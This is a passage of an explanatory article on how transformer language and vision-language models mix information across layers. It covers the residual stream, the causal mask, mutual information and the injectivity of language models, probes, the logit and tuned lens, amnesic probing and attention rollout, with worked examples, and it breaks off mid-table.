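# How transformers combine their inputs across layers, and whether processing proceeds in phases

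## How a transformer carries its inputs from layer to layer

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of a photograph. It keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each item and revises these vectors through a series of layers that share the same design. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the architecture for machine translation, with two stacks of six layers each. Most language models now use a single stack with many more layers, and many vision-language models feed images into that stack along with the text.

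Each vector that enters the first layer describes one item. After the last layer, the model derives its next word from a single vector, so the contents of many items have to be combined in between. To find out at which layers this happens, researchers measure some quantity at every layer and plot it against depth, looking for a pattern. Some conclude that processing has distinct phases. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes four, but describes the boundaries as fuzzy. Researchers agree less about where inputs of different kinds are combined. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an open debate whether image and text align in the early layers or the middle ones. Both questions depend on what a layer can do with its inputs.

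### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The English-German model of Vaswani and colleagues had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. Each token takes up one position, a numbered slot in the sequence, and the model looks up a starting vector for it, called an embedding, in a table. This lookup does not capture word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added to each embedding a second vector, built from sine and cosine waves, that depends only on the position.

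After the embedding, each position has a vector whose length stays the same through every layer, from a few hundred numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the stream, so the vector after any layer equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all layers so far. Earlier layers affect later ones only through the stream, which does no processing itself.

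What a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some components do this. The stream's limited space makes this plausible, since halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1. A position can therefore lose information as well as gain it from layer to layer, so a curve of that information against depth need not rise.

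The plain sum holds for one common design, "pre-norm", in which the model rescales only the copy of the vector that each component takes as input. Most current models use this design, whereas the original transformer rescaled the whole vector after every addition. For pre-norm models, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes the stream as the starting vector plus every update, with the rescaling absorbed into the other terms. Most papers leave rescaling out of their equations in the same way, although it makes an old contribution count for less as the total grows.

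### What happens inside one layer

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the update for one layer as

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ as layer $\ell$ receives it, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention, $f_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its feed-forward block, and $h_i^{\ell}$ is the result. The layer number $\ell$ runs from 1 to $L$, the position $i$ from 1 to $N$, and $h_i^0$ is the vector that enters the stack.

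Attention starts by multiplying each position's vector with three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every source position $j$ and divides by the square root of the key's length. A softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to 1. The output is a weighted sum of values, mapped back to the width of the stream by a fourth matrix:

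$$a_i^{\ell} = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}^{k}\, W_O^{k} W_V^{k}\, h_j^{\ell-1}$$

The index $k$ counts the attention heads, which perform this operation in parallel, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads' outputs add together. They also show that the formula separately determines where content comes from, through the queries and keys, and what part of the source vector moves and in what form, through $W_V$ and $W_O$. A plot of attention weights shows only where content comes from. A large weight on a source whose value is close to zero moves almost nothing. This happens with attention sinks, which are positions, usually the first, that receive much attention but contribute little content.

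The feed-forward block consists of two more matrices with a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them:

$$f_i^{\ell} = W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1(h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell})\big)$$

The feed-forward block applies the same function at every position and uses no information from other positions, so the only position index in its formula is $i$. According to a review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), such blocks often transform features and retrieve facts that the model learned in training. In some models, such as the Pythia family, attention and the feed-forward block run at the same time, so the bracket no longer includes $a_i^{\ell}$. As Lad and colleagues note, Pythia's first feed-forward block therefore depends only on the current token.

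Attention is therefore the only operation that moves content between positions. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with no layers can only predict the next token from the present one, at best learning that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Because content can move only through attention, researchers can test which links carry it by cutting some of them, a method called attention knockout. If the answer gets worse, the content that mattered must have travelled over those links.

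Attention can move content between positions without combining it, because once the attention weights are set, it only adds vectors. Suppose a head copies something about "man" into the position of "shirt". The stream at "shirt" then holds both contents, but computing something that depends on them jointly may require the feed-forward block, in this layer or a much later one. The dot product of query and key can also combine content, since it compares two positions directly. Content may therefore arrive at a position many layers before the model uses it jointly with what was already there.

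### The causal mask

A language model produces text from left to right, so a position must not draw on tokens that come later. The causal mask enforces this by adding $-\infty$ to the score of every source with $j > i$ before the softmax, which makes the weight exactly zero. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1 in every head of every layer. The last position, $N$, can attend to every position, and the model uses it to predict the next token. The model multiplies $h_N^L$ by an output matrix to get a score for each entry in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

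The vectors at each position therefore do not depend on later positions. If the last word of a prompt changes, the vectors at all earlier positions stay the same in every layer.

Depth also limits how many times content can move between positions. Attention in layer $\ell$ uses the states of other positions after layer $\ell-1$, so moving content from position A to B and then from B to C takes two layers. A stack of $L$ layers allows at most $L$ such steps.

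### How an image enters

Most vision-language models join three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. LLaVA-1.5, built from public data, is a simple and much-studied example (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). Its encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The encoder takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and produces a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patch vectors (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). The connector, a small two-layer network, maps each patch vector into the embedding space of the language model, Vicuna. The 576 resulting vectors go in front of the text vectors, and the language model processes them all in the same way. The 7-billion-parameter version has 24 layers in the encoder and 32 in the language model (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026).

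Training has two stages. According to Palacios and colleagues, the first uses 558,000 image-text pairs and adjusts only the connector, while the second uses 665,000 instruction examples and adjusts both the connector and the language model. The encoder does not change in either stage.

The encoder is itself a transformer without a causal mask. The patches exchange information over many layers before they reach the language model, so the vector in position 1 may already carry information about the whole picture. A measurement that begins at the language model's first layer misses this mixing.

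Other connectors also reduce the number of image vectors. A table in *Semantic Equitable Clustering* (2024) lists 32 for BLIP-2 and 256 for Qwen-VL. LLaVA-NeXT instead encodes up to five views of an image separately and passes on as many as 2,880 vectors.

Cross-attention designs keep the image out of the language model's sequence, so there are no image positions for which to plot a curve. In Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, an additional attention layer follows every fourth self-attention block. It takes its queries from the text positions and its keys and values from the image encoder, much as the translation model of Vaswani and colleagues used cross-attention to read the source sentence. Image content can reach the text only at these layers, and multimodal training does not change the language weights. Cambrian-8B also uses cross-attention, but inside its connector, to compress the output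 of several encoders before the language model receives it.

### What counts as an input

The inputs a transformer combines vary widely in size. The smallest are word pieces. If the vocabulary lacks a word, the model receives it in fragments and has to put them together, which Lad and colleagues place in the early layers. Facts are larger. For example, a prompt may state that Anna lives in Turin and that Turin is in Italy, then ask for Anna's country. If the prompt leaves out the second fact, the model has to supply it from its weights, and that half of the task doesn't require moving content between positions.

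A prompt may also contain worked examples followed by a new case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that information from the examples reaches the new case in the attention step. Finally, the inputs may come from different modalities, such as an image and a question about it.

The same equations apply to all of these inputs, since they all reach the layers as vectors at positions (or, with cross-attention, as vectors from an encoder). But the number of layers needed to combine them may differ. Combining two neighbouring word pieces takes a single transfer of information, while comparing two objects in a photograph probably takes several.

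### One prompt through 32 layers

Liu and colleagues give an example that is simple enough to trace. The image shows a man in a yellow shirt, the question is "What is the color of the shirt that the man is wearing?", and an instruction asks for a single word or phrase. The answer is "Yellow." Suppose the same prompt goes into the 32-layer LLaVA-1.5. The patches fill positions 1 to 576. If the text comes to 25 tokens, it fills positions 577 to 601. (The real chat format adds a few more tokens, the last of which opens the model's turn.)

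Before layer 1, no position holds enough information to answer the question. Some patch vectors represent yellow cloth, but nothing marks them as the patches the question is about. The position of "shirt" holds the word but no information from the image, the position of "color" holds the attribute but not the object it applies to, and position 601 holds a full stop. After layer 32, the vector at position 601 has to make "Yellow" more likely than "Red", and also more likely than "The", which would begin a full sentence. This requires information about which object the question asks about, which patches show it, what colour they are and what answer format was requested.

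Because the image comes before the question, the mask prevents image positions from receiving any information from the question. At each layer, the 576 image vectors are therefore the same whether the user asks about the shirt or the weather, so the model has to select the shirt at the text positions. This restriction would not apply if the question came before the image.

The colour could still reach position 601 by two routes. The position of "shirt" could get the colour from the right patches, say in layer 10, and position 601 could get it from there in layer 11 or later. Or position 601 could first gather the question and then get the colour directly from the patches. Both routes fit easily into 32 layers, and a model could use some of each, so one has to measure a trained model to find out what it does.

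### Layer-wise profiles

A layer-wise profile is a quantity measured at every layer and plotted against depth. To compare models with different numbers of layers, researchers often use relative depth, $\ell/L$, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 8 of the 32-layer LLaVA-1.5 and layer 10 of the 40-layer version both have a relative depth of 0.25. This convention assumes that a deeper model spreads the same process over more layers, which may be wrong. Lad and colleagues compare models of 12 to 48 layers. If joining word pieces took four layers in all of them, it would end at a relative depth of 0.33 in the 12-layer model and 0.08 in the 48-layer model.

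Smaller differences in convention can also mislead readers. Palacios and colleagues number LLaVA's layers from 0 to 31, while others number them from 1 to 32. A measurement can also be taken halfway through a layer, after attention and before the feed-forward block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses a separate symbol for this state.

The quantity on the vertical axis matters more. Lad and colleagues plot, among other things, the share of attention that goes to the five preceding tokens, the size of the attention output relative to that of the feed-forward block, and the change in the model's prediction when they delete a layer. Palacios and colleagues instead examine the stream itself, checking at each layer whether prompts about the same class of object have similar vectors at the last position. A quantity computed from the stream reflects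 everything accumulated up to that layer, whereas one computed from $a_i^{\ell}$ or $f_i^{\ell}$ concerns a single layer, so the two curves can peak in quite different places without contradicting each other.

The choice of positions can matter just as much. In the shirt prompt, 576 of the 601 positions are image patches, so a plain average over positions is 96% image. For one head in one layer, the mask permits 180,901 links, counting each position's link to itself. Of these, 166,176 run from patch to patch, 14,400 from a patch to a text position, and 325 between text positions. An unweighted average over links would mostly describe links between patches, and the few links that carry the word "shirt" to the last position would hardly affect it. A profile of the last position alone avoids this problem, but it leaves out whatever the position of "shirt" had gathered by layer 10.

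## Information that is present, readable or used

Saying that layer 10 of LLaVA-1.5 contains the colour of a shirt in an image could mean that the information is present, readable or used. It is present if the vectors at layer 10 vary with the colour, readable if a simple classifier can work out the colour from those vectors, and used if the model's answer depends on the colour information in them. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, because information can be present without being readable, and readable without being used.

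### Presence and mutual information

Shannon's information theory gives a measure of presence. The entropy $H(Y)$ of a variable is the uncertainty about it in bits. If the shirts in a set of photographs are equally often yellow, red, blue and green, the entropy of the colour is 2 bits. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows $X$. Mutual information is the difference:

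$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

If the state at layer 10 determines the colour, its mutual information with the colour is 2 bits. If the state only narrows the choice to two equally likely colours, the mutual information is 1 bit. Mutual information describes a set of prompts, not a single prompt. If every shirt in the set is yellow, $H(Y)$ is zero, so no layer has any information about colour.

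The data-processing inequality limits what computation can do to this quantity. For any function $t$,

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

Write $S^{\ell}$ for the vectors at all positions after layer $\ell$. The next layer computes $S^{\ell+1}$ from $S^{\ell}$ and its own fixed weights, so $S^{\ell+1}$ cannot have more information about the input than $S^{\ell}$ had. For the whole sequence, the curve of mutual information against depth can stay flat or fall, but it can never rise. (In cross-attention designs this holds only if the encoder's output counts as part of the state, since image content keeps arriving at later layers.)

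A position can gain information through attention. The embedding of "shirt" is the same whatever the shirt's colour, so that position starts with 0 bits about the colour but may have 2 bits some layers later. The only limit is the combined information that was in the positions it can attend to.

The model's stored knowledge doesn't add to the total either. In the prompt that places Anna in Turin but omits that Turin is in Italy, the word "Turin" already contains all the information about Anna's country before layer 1, because the city determines the country. Retrieving the missing fact doesn't change the mutual information, although the country may become much easier to read.

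### Language models almost never lose information about a prompt

The inequality allows information to be lost as it passes through the layers, but Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that decoder-only language models, which read text under a causal mask, are almost surely injective. This means that two different prompts always give different vectors at the last position, even though normalisation discards some properties of a vector and attention averages many vectors into one.

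The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' last vectors as a function of the model's parameters. Softmax, normalisation and smooth activation functions such as GELU are all real-analytic (near any point, a convergent power series describes them), so the distance is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, such as a curve in a plane. A single parameter setting that gives the two prompts different last vectors rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, the network can be set to pass the embedding through unchanged. If they first differ earlier, an attention head can be set so that the last position attends almost entirely to that earlier token. Random initialisation therefore has probability zero of giving the two prompts the same last vector, and because the number of prompts up to a given length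 is finite, this holds for all pairs at once.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that training has zero probability of pushing the parameters into the thin set where collisions occur. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of parameter space but, outside exceptional points, cannot flatten it to zero volume. The probability of a collision therefore remains zero after any finite number of steps, with or without mini-batches.

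They also looked for collisions in six trained models, comparing about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts, and found none at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last, against a collision threshold of 0.000001. A second search took the 10 prompts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions. Finally, they recovered prompts from the vectors with an algorithm that works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. For 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token, in 28 seconds on average. But it needs the vectors at all positions of a layer, and recovering a prompt efficiently from the last vector alone remains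 unsolved.

Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the argument to each layer separately and tested Llama-3 and Qwen models. He found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a small number of collisions, mostly in the deeper layers. He found that distances between prompts grow with depth mainly because the vectors get longer. Once he corrected for length, separation stayed roughly constant, which makes the rise from 0.001 to 0.620 less meaningful.

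The theorem assumes exact real numbers, and von Strauss places activation functions with a kink, such as ReLU, just outside its formal scope. Nikolaou and colleagues name multimodal models as an open problem, so the result may not cover LLaVA's image positions.

For text, though, the theorem changes what a claim of lost information can mean. Because of the causal mask, the vector at any position is also the last vector of a shorter prompt, so the theorem applies to it, and it almost surely identifies all the text up to and including its own token. Later layers may cancel earlier contributions to the residual stream, but they will almost never remove all trace of that information. If a study reports that layer 20 has lost the word order, the word order must have become harder to read, or too weak to matter.

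Exact mutual information is a poor tool for finding phases. At the last position of a language model, mutual information with the prompt would reach its maximum as soon as attention had reached the whole prompt, and would stay there through the final layer. This is because a difference of 0.001 between two long vectors counts in full, even if no later layer responds to it.

### Readable information depends on the reader

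Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted message in code. In Shannon's sense it has as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, but nobody without the key can do anything with it. They therefore fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer may use and define

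$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The left-hand formula gives the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the family can achieve. The right-hand formula gives how much seeing $X$ lowers that surprise, compared with seeing nothing ($\varnothing$). This reduction equals ordinary mutual information if the family contains every possible function. If the family contains only linear models, it is the information a linear classifier can extract.

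Computation can increase readable information in this sense, as when deciphering a message makes it readable. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation because the computation only makes existing information more usable. This disagreement is about wording. Shannon information obeys the inequality but readable information doesn't, so a curve of readable information can rise with depth even when measured over the whole sequence.

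Researchers usually test whether information is readable with a linear probe. They freeze the model, collect its vectors $h$ at one layer along with labels such as "noun" or "verb", and train a classifier of the form $g(Wh + b)$ to predict the labels. High accuracy on new examples shows that the property is readable by a linear rule at that layer. The accuracy should be compared with a baseline, since some labels are easy to guess. In one named-entity dataset, always choosing the most common label is right 86% of the time, so a probe with 94% accuracy improves on that baseline by only 8 percentage points.

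A probe can also do well by learning the task itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends a control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. The difference between the two accuracies, called selectivity, shows how much of the success comes from the model's vectors and how much from the probe's capacity to memorise. The risk grows with the probe's power, and a sufficiently complex probe can construct a property out of noise. The survey therefore advises using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random vectors. It also notes that a probe may fail either because the information is absent or because the probe is too weak. For text in a decoder-only model, the injectivity theorem almost rules out the possibility that the information is absent.

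### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A probe needs labels and training. The logit lens needs neither, because it reads intermediate layers with the model's own output map. It applies that map to the vector at layer $\ell$ and leaves out what the later layers would add:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h^{\ell}) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h^{\ell}]\, W_U$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix and LayerNorm is the final normalisation. This gives a provisional prediction of the next token at every layer. The method was invented in 2020 for GPT-2, where these predictions approach the final prediction fairly steadily.

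The logit lens fails in some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*) found that it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the current input token. It was also biased towards certain words. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the average predictions of the 160-million- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ from each other by only 0.0068 bits.

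Belrose and colleagues attribute the logit lens's failures to two causes. First, the average of what the later layers add may not be zero, so a model may depend on that average as a constant correction, which the logit lens leaves out. Second, the same feature may point in different directions at different layers, which they call representational drift, whereas the output matrix is fitted to the directions used at the last layer.

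Their tuned lens corrects both by giving each layer a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned constant $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_{\ell}(h^{\ell}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_{\ell} h^{\ell} + b_{\ell})$$

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own final prediction rather than the true next word, so training does not reward it for predicting the text better than the model does. It had lower bias and made better predictions than the logit lens across the models tested, including models with 20 billion parameters.

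A small example shows how the logit lens can miss what a probe finds. Suppose that layer 10 stores "yellow or red" in the first coordinate of the vector, that the output matrix reads this choice from the second coordinate, and that layer 25 copies the first to the second. A linear probe at layer 10 can use the first coordinate to get every case right. The logit lens reads the choice from the second coordinate, so it finds nothing until layer 25. The tuned lens can learn to swap the coordinates, so it would also succeed at layer 10.

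Even the tuned lens shows only information relevant to predicting the next token. In the shirt question, the word after "shirt" is "that". If the position of "shirt" had collected the colour by layer 10, a good lens there would still show "that", and only a probe trained on colours would reveal the yellow. The information may therefore arrive earlier than the answer appears in a lens plot.

### A bit split between two positions

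The gap between presence and readability is widest when a message is split between the tokens at two positions, so that neither token alone reveals it. Suppose the message is a single bit $m$ and the key $k$ is a bit chosen by a fair coin toss. The prompt gives the coded bit $c = m \oplus k$ at position 5 and the key at position 9. The operation $\oplus$ (XOR) gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same, so computing $c \oplus k$ recovers the message.

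Before layer 1, each position holds only its own token. Knowing either $c$ or $k$ alone leaves the message $m$ at 50–50, so the mutual information with $m$ is zero at both positions, and no probe, however powerful, could read the message from either one. Together $c$ and $k$ determine $m$, so the sequence contains the full bit from the start. This is an extreme case of synergy, which is information that two sources give only when taken together. A plot that examines one position at a time, or averages those results over positions, shows zero information about $m$ at this stage.

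A linear probe fails even if it receives both vectors. Its best prediction is 50% for every combination, so the vectors give it no readable information as Xu and colleagues define the term. A straight boundary can still sort three of the four combinations correctly, and a probe with one hidden layer can sort all four.

After attention has run, position 9 can hold both $c$ and $k$, and by the injectivity theorem it almost surely does, though perhaps faintly. The message is then present at a single position, but it isn't linearly readable there until a feed-forward block computes the XOR. The linear probe's accuracy may jump at that layer, although the transfer happened earlier. If the model then answers with the message, it has depended on the coded bit all along, including at layers where no linear probe could recover the message.

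### Testing whether the model uses the information

To show that a model uses information, researchers have to change something inside the model and watch the output. They can cut attention links (attention knockout), copy part of a vector from one prompt into another, or delete the information at a chosen layer.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, chose deletion. They worked with BERT, a transformer without a causal mask that learns to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property and then removed the direction $w$ on which it relied:

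$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

They repeated this with new probes until none could do better than always guessing the most common label, then passed the resulting vector to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives their results as percentages, for last-layer vectors of words that BERT could see.

| Property removed | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
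|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can read the phrase boundaries, beating the baseline by about 25 points, but removing them does not hurt BERT's performance. Across all the properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal. They suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and that the last layer still holds them. If so, anyone relying on a probe of the last layer would conclude that BERT uses them much later than it does.

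The result concerns one place in one setting. When BERT had to predict masked words, the task it was trained on, removing the start boundaries lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing the end boundaries lowered it to 56.2%. These losses are small but larger than those from random removal. An unchanged output also doesn't prove that a model ignores the information, because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, the model may hold a second copy or reach the same answer by another path. The procedure also removes only what a linear probe can read, so the boundaries may well remain in some other form.

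Large effects need as much caution as null results. To remove grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers, which left little information of any kind. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test with two methods that remove only 41 directions. Accuracy fell by about 15 points with one method and 7 with the other, compared with 87 in the original test. Removing 41 random directions lowered it by less than half a point. BERT therefore does use grammatical relations, but far less than first reported. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the phrase-boundary test, in which the original method had removed only 36 and 22 directions. That method's known fault is removing too much, which cannot explain the null result.

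### How the training task shapes the curves

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, plotted some of the earliest curves showing how information changes across a transformer's layers. They trained three kinds of six-layer model on the same English sentences, with the same architecture and starting values. One kind was the encoder of a translation system, another predicted the next word, and the third predicted masked words. Any difference between the curves should therefore come from the training task.

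They asked how much information a position's vector contains about the token that entered there. Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors of 512 numbers, so they collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted the vectors at each layer into 10,000 clusters. They then computed the mutual information between the cluster label and the token.

In the next-word model, information about the input token fell from layer to layer. It fell much less in the translation encoder, which makes sense because the decoder still has to translate the word. In the masked-word model it fell at first, then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues called the fall context encoding and the recovery token reconstruction, and noted that such a recovery is possible for one position but not for a whole layer. Information about the output rose with depth in both the next-word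 and masked-word models. A separate test of whether a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word gave nearly the same curves for the input token, and the findings held across data sets and random initializations.

The injectivity theorem implies that each vector in a next-word model almost surely still identifies its own token at every layer, so the true mutual information cannot have fallen as the curve did. (The theorem doesn't cover the other two models, which have no causal mask. The argument is slightly informal even for the next-word model, because the standard design that Voita and colleagues followed uses ReLU.) Voita and colleagues measured the information in each vector's cluster label, which is a function of the vector and so cannot hold more information about the token than the vector does. A label with 10,000 possible values holds at most 13.3 bits, and identifying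 one of 1,000 tokens can take about 10 of them. As the context comes to determine which vectors lie close together, fewer bits remain for the token. The curve therefore describes what dominates the arrangement of the vectors, which is a kind of readable information, read by clustering.

Later work has supported the rise in information about the output better than the decline in information about the input. Using the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues found that predictions improve from layer to layer in much larger language models. But in their logit-lens results for BLOOM and OPT-125M, the current token remains the top prediction through more than half of the layers, so the point at which a model appears to discard its input can depend on the method used to decode its hidden states.

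## Measuring how much each position takes from the others

The injectivity theorem holds regardless of how much of a position's vector comes from other positions, a share called mixing. By layer 10, the share for the position of "shirt" could be nine tenths or one thousandth. Nobody can read it directly from the vector, because the vector is a sum, and a sum doesn't show what was added. Researchers have therefore proposed a series of estimates, which differ mainly in how much of the layer they take into account.

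### From attention weights to rollout

The simplest estimate averages the attention weights over the $H$ heads of a layer and counts all the weight on other positions as mixing:

$$m_i = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}^{k}$$

Attention weights leave out the values, the residual connection (which adds back a position's old vector), normalisation and the feed-forward block. They are also hard to interpret beyond the first layer. A weight of 0.6 on position 2 in layer 5 applies to the vector that position 2 holds after four layers, which already blends several tokens.

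Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, dealt with the blending and, roughly, with the residual connection. Their method, attention rollout, averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix and multiplies the results:

$$\hat{A}^{\ell} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{\ell} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R^{\ell} = \hat{A}^{\ell}\,\hat{A}^{\ell-1}\cdots\hat{A}^{1}$$

The entry $R^{\ell}_{ij}$ estimates how much of position $i$ after layer $\ell$ comes from input token $j$, summed over every path between them. Rollout still omits the values, normalisation and the feed-forward block, and it assumes that attention and the residual connection always contribute equally.

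Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer encoder trained to decide whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one input token at a time, recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared the resulting ranking of tokens with the rankings from raw attention weights and from rollout. The correlation for raw weights was highest in the first layer, at 0.69, the only layer at which each position still holds a single token. It was −0.11 in the third layer and 0.29 in the last. For rollout, the correlation rose steadily across the layers from 0.32 to 0.71.

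### Three tokens and two layers

A small example shows what rollout computes. Suppose three tokens pass through two layers with these attention matrices, where row $i$ gives the weights of token $i$:

$$A^{1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0.2&0.6&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{2}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.3&0.7&0\\0.6&0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging each with the identity gives

$$\hat{A}^{1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.25&0.75&0\\0.1&0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat{A}^{2}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.15&0.85&0\\0.3&0.1&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

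The last row of the product $\hat{A}^{2}\hat{A}^{1}$ describes token 3 after both layers:

$$0.3\,(1,0,0)+0.1\,(0.25,0.75,0)+0.6\,(0.1,0.3,0.6)=(0.385,\;0.255,\;0.36)$$

Token 1 contributes the largest share to token 3, through three paths: directly in layer 2 (0.3), through token 2 (0.025), and through what token 3 took from it in layer 1 (0.06). Token 2 contributes through two paths, and token 3's own input through only one, by remaining at its position.

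Weighting each contribution by its length takes the values into account, but it doesn't change the shares if every value vector has length 1 after the output matrix, every residual vector has length 1, and each position's own value points the same way as its residual. In layer 2, token 3 then receives contributions of length 0.6, 0.2 and 1.2 (0.2 from attention plus 1 from the residual). These add up to 2, so the shares are again 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6.

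If token 1's value vector shrinks to a tenth of its length in both layers, those lengths become 0.06, 0.2 and 1.2, and the shares become 0.041, 0.137 and 0.822. The same correction in layer 1 changes token 3's row to 0.011, 0.330 and 0.659, and token 2's row to 0.032 and 0.968. The table compares the results for token 3 after both layers.

| Measure | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
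| Raw attention in layer 2 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Rollout | 0.385 | 0.255 | 0.360 |
| Length-weighted, token 1's value at a tenth | 0.055 | 0.404 | 0.542 |

Token 1 has gone from the largest contributor to the smallest, although no attention weight has changed.

### Weighing contributions by their length

Real models do shrink values in this way. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) replaced the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ with the length of the vector that attention moves between positions, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$, where $f$ applies the value and output matrices. They ran the 12-layer BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator tokens that mark the end of a passage received very large attention weights but contributed little, because $\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$ tended to be small when the weight was large (their rank correlation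 was −0.69). These tokens behave much like attention sinks. Common words had shorter value vectors than rare ones, but attention weights showed no such pattern. The values therefore partly control how much BERT takes from a word.

A year later, the same group added the residual connection and normalisation. Normalisation looks like an obstacle, since it divides by a number that depends on the whole vector. But for any given input that number is fixed, so the division can apply to each contribution separately and the pieces still add up exactly. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, then defined a mixing ratio:

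$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{context}}\rVert}{\lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{context}}\rVert + \lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow i}\rVert}$$

The first term is the summed contribution of all other positions, and the second is the contribution of the position's own vector. They computed this ratio and four cruder versions of it on the same text. Each figure is a per-layer percentage, averaged over tokens and layers.

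| What the measure counts | BERT-base, mean | BERT-base, range | RoBERTa-base, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 45.0–100.0 | 95.8 |
| Lengths of the weighted values | 85.2 | 4.9–100.0 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights, residual fixed at half | 48.6 | 22.5–50.0 | 47.9 |
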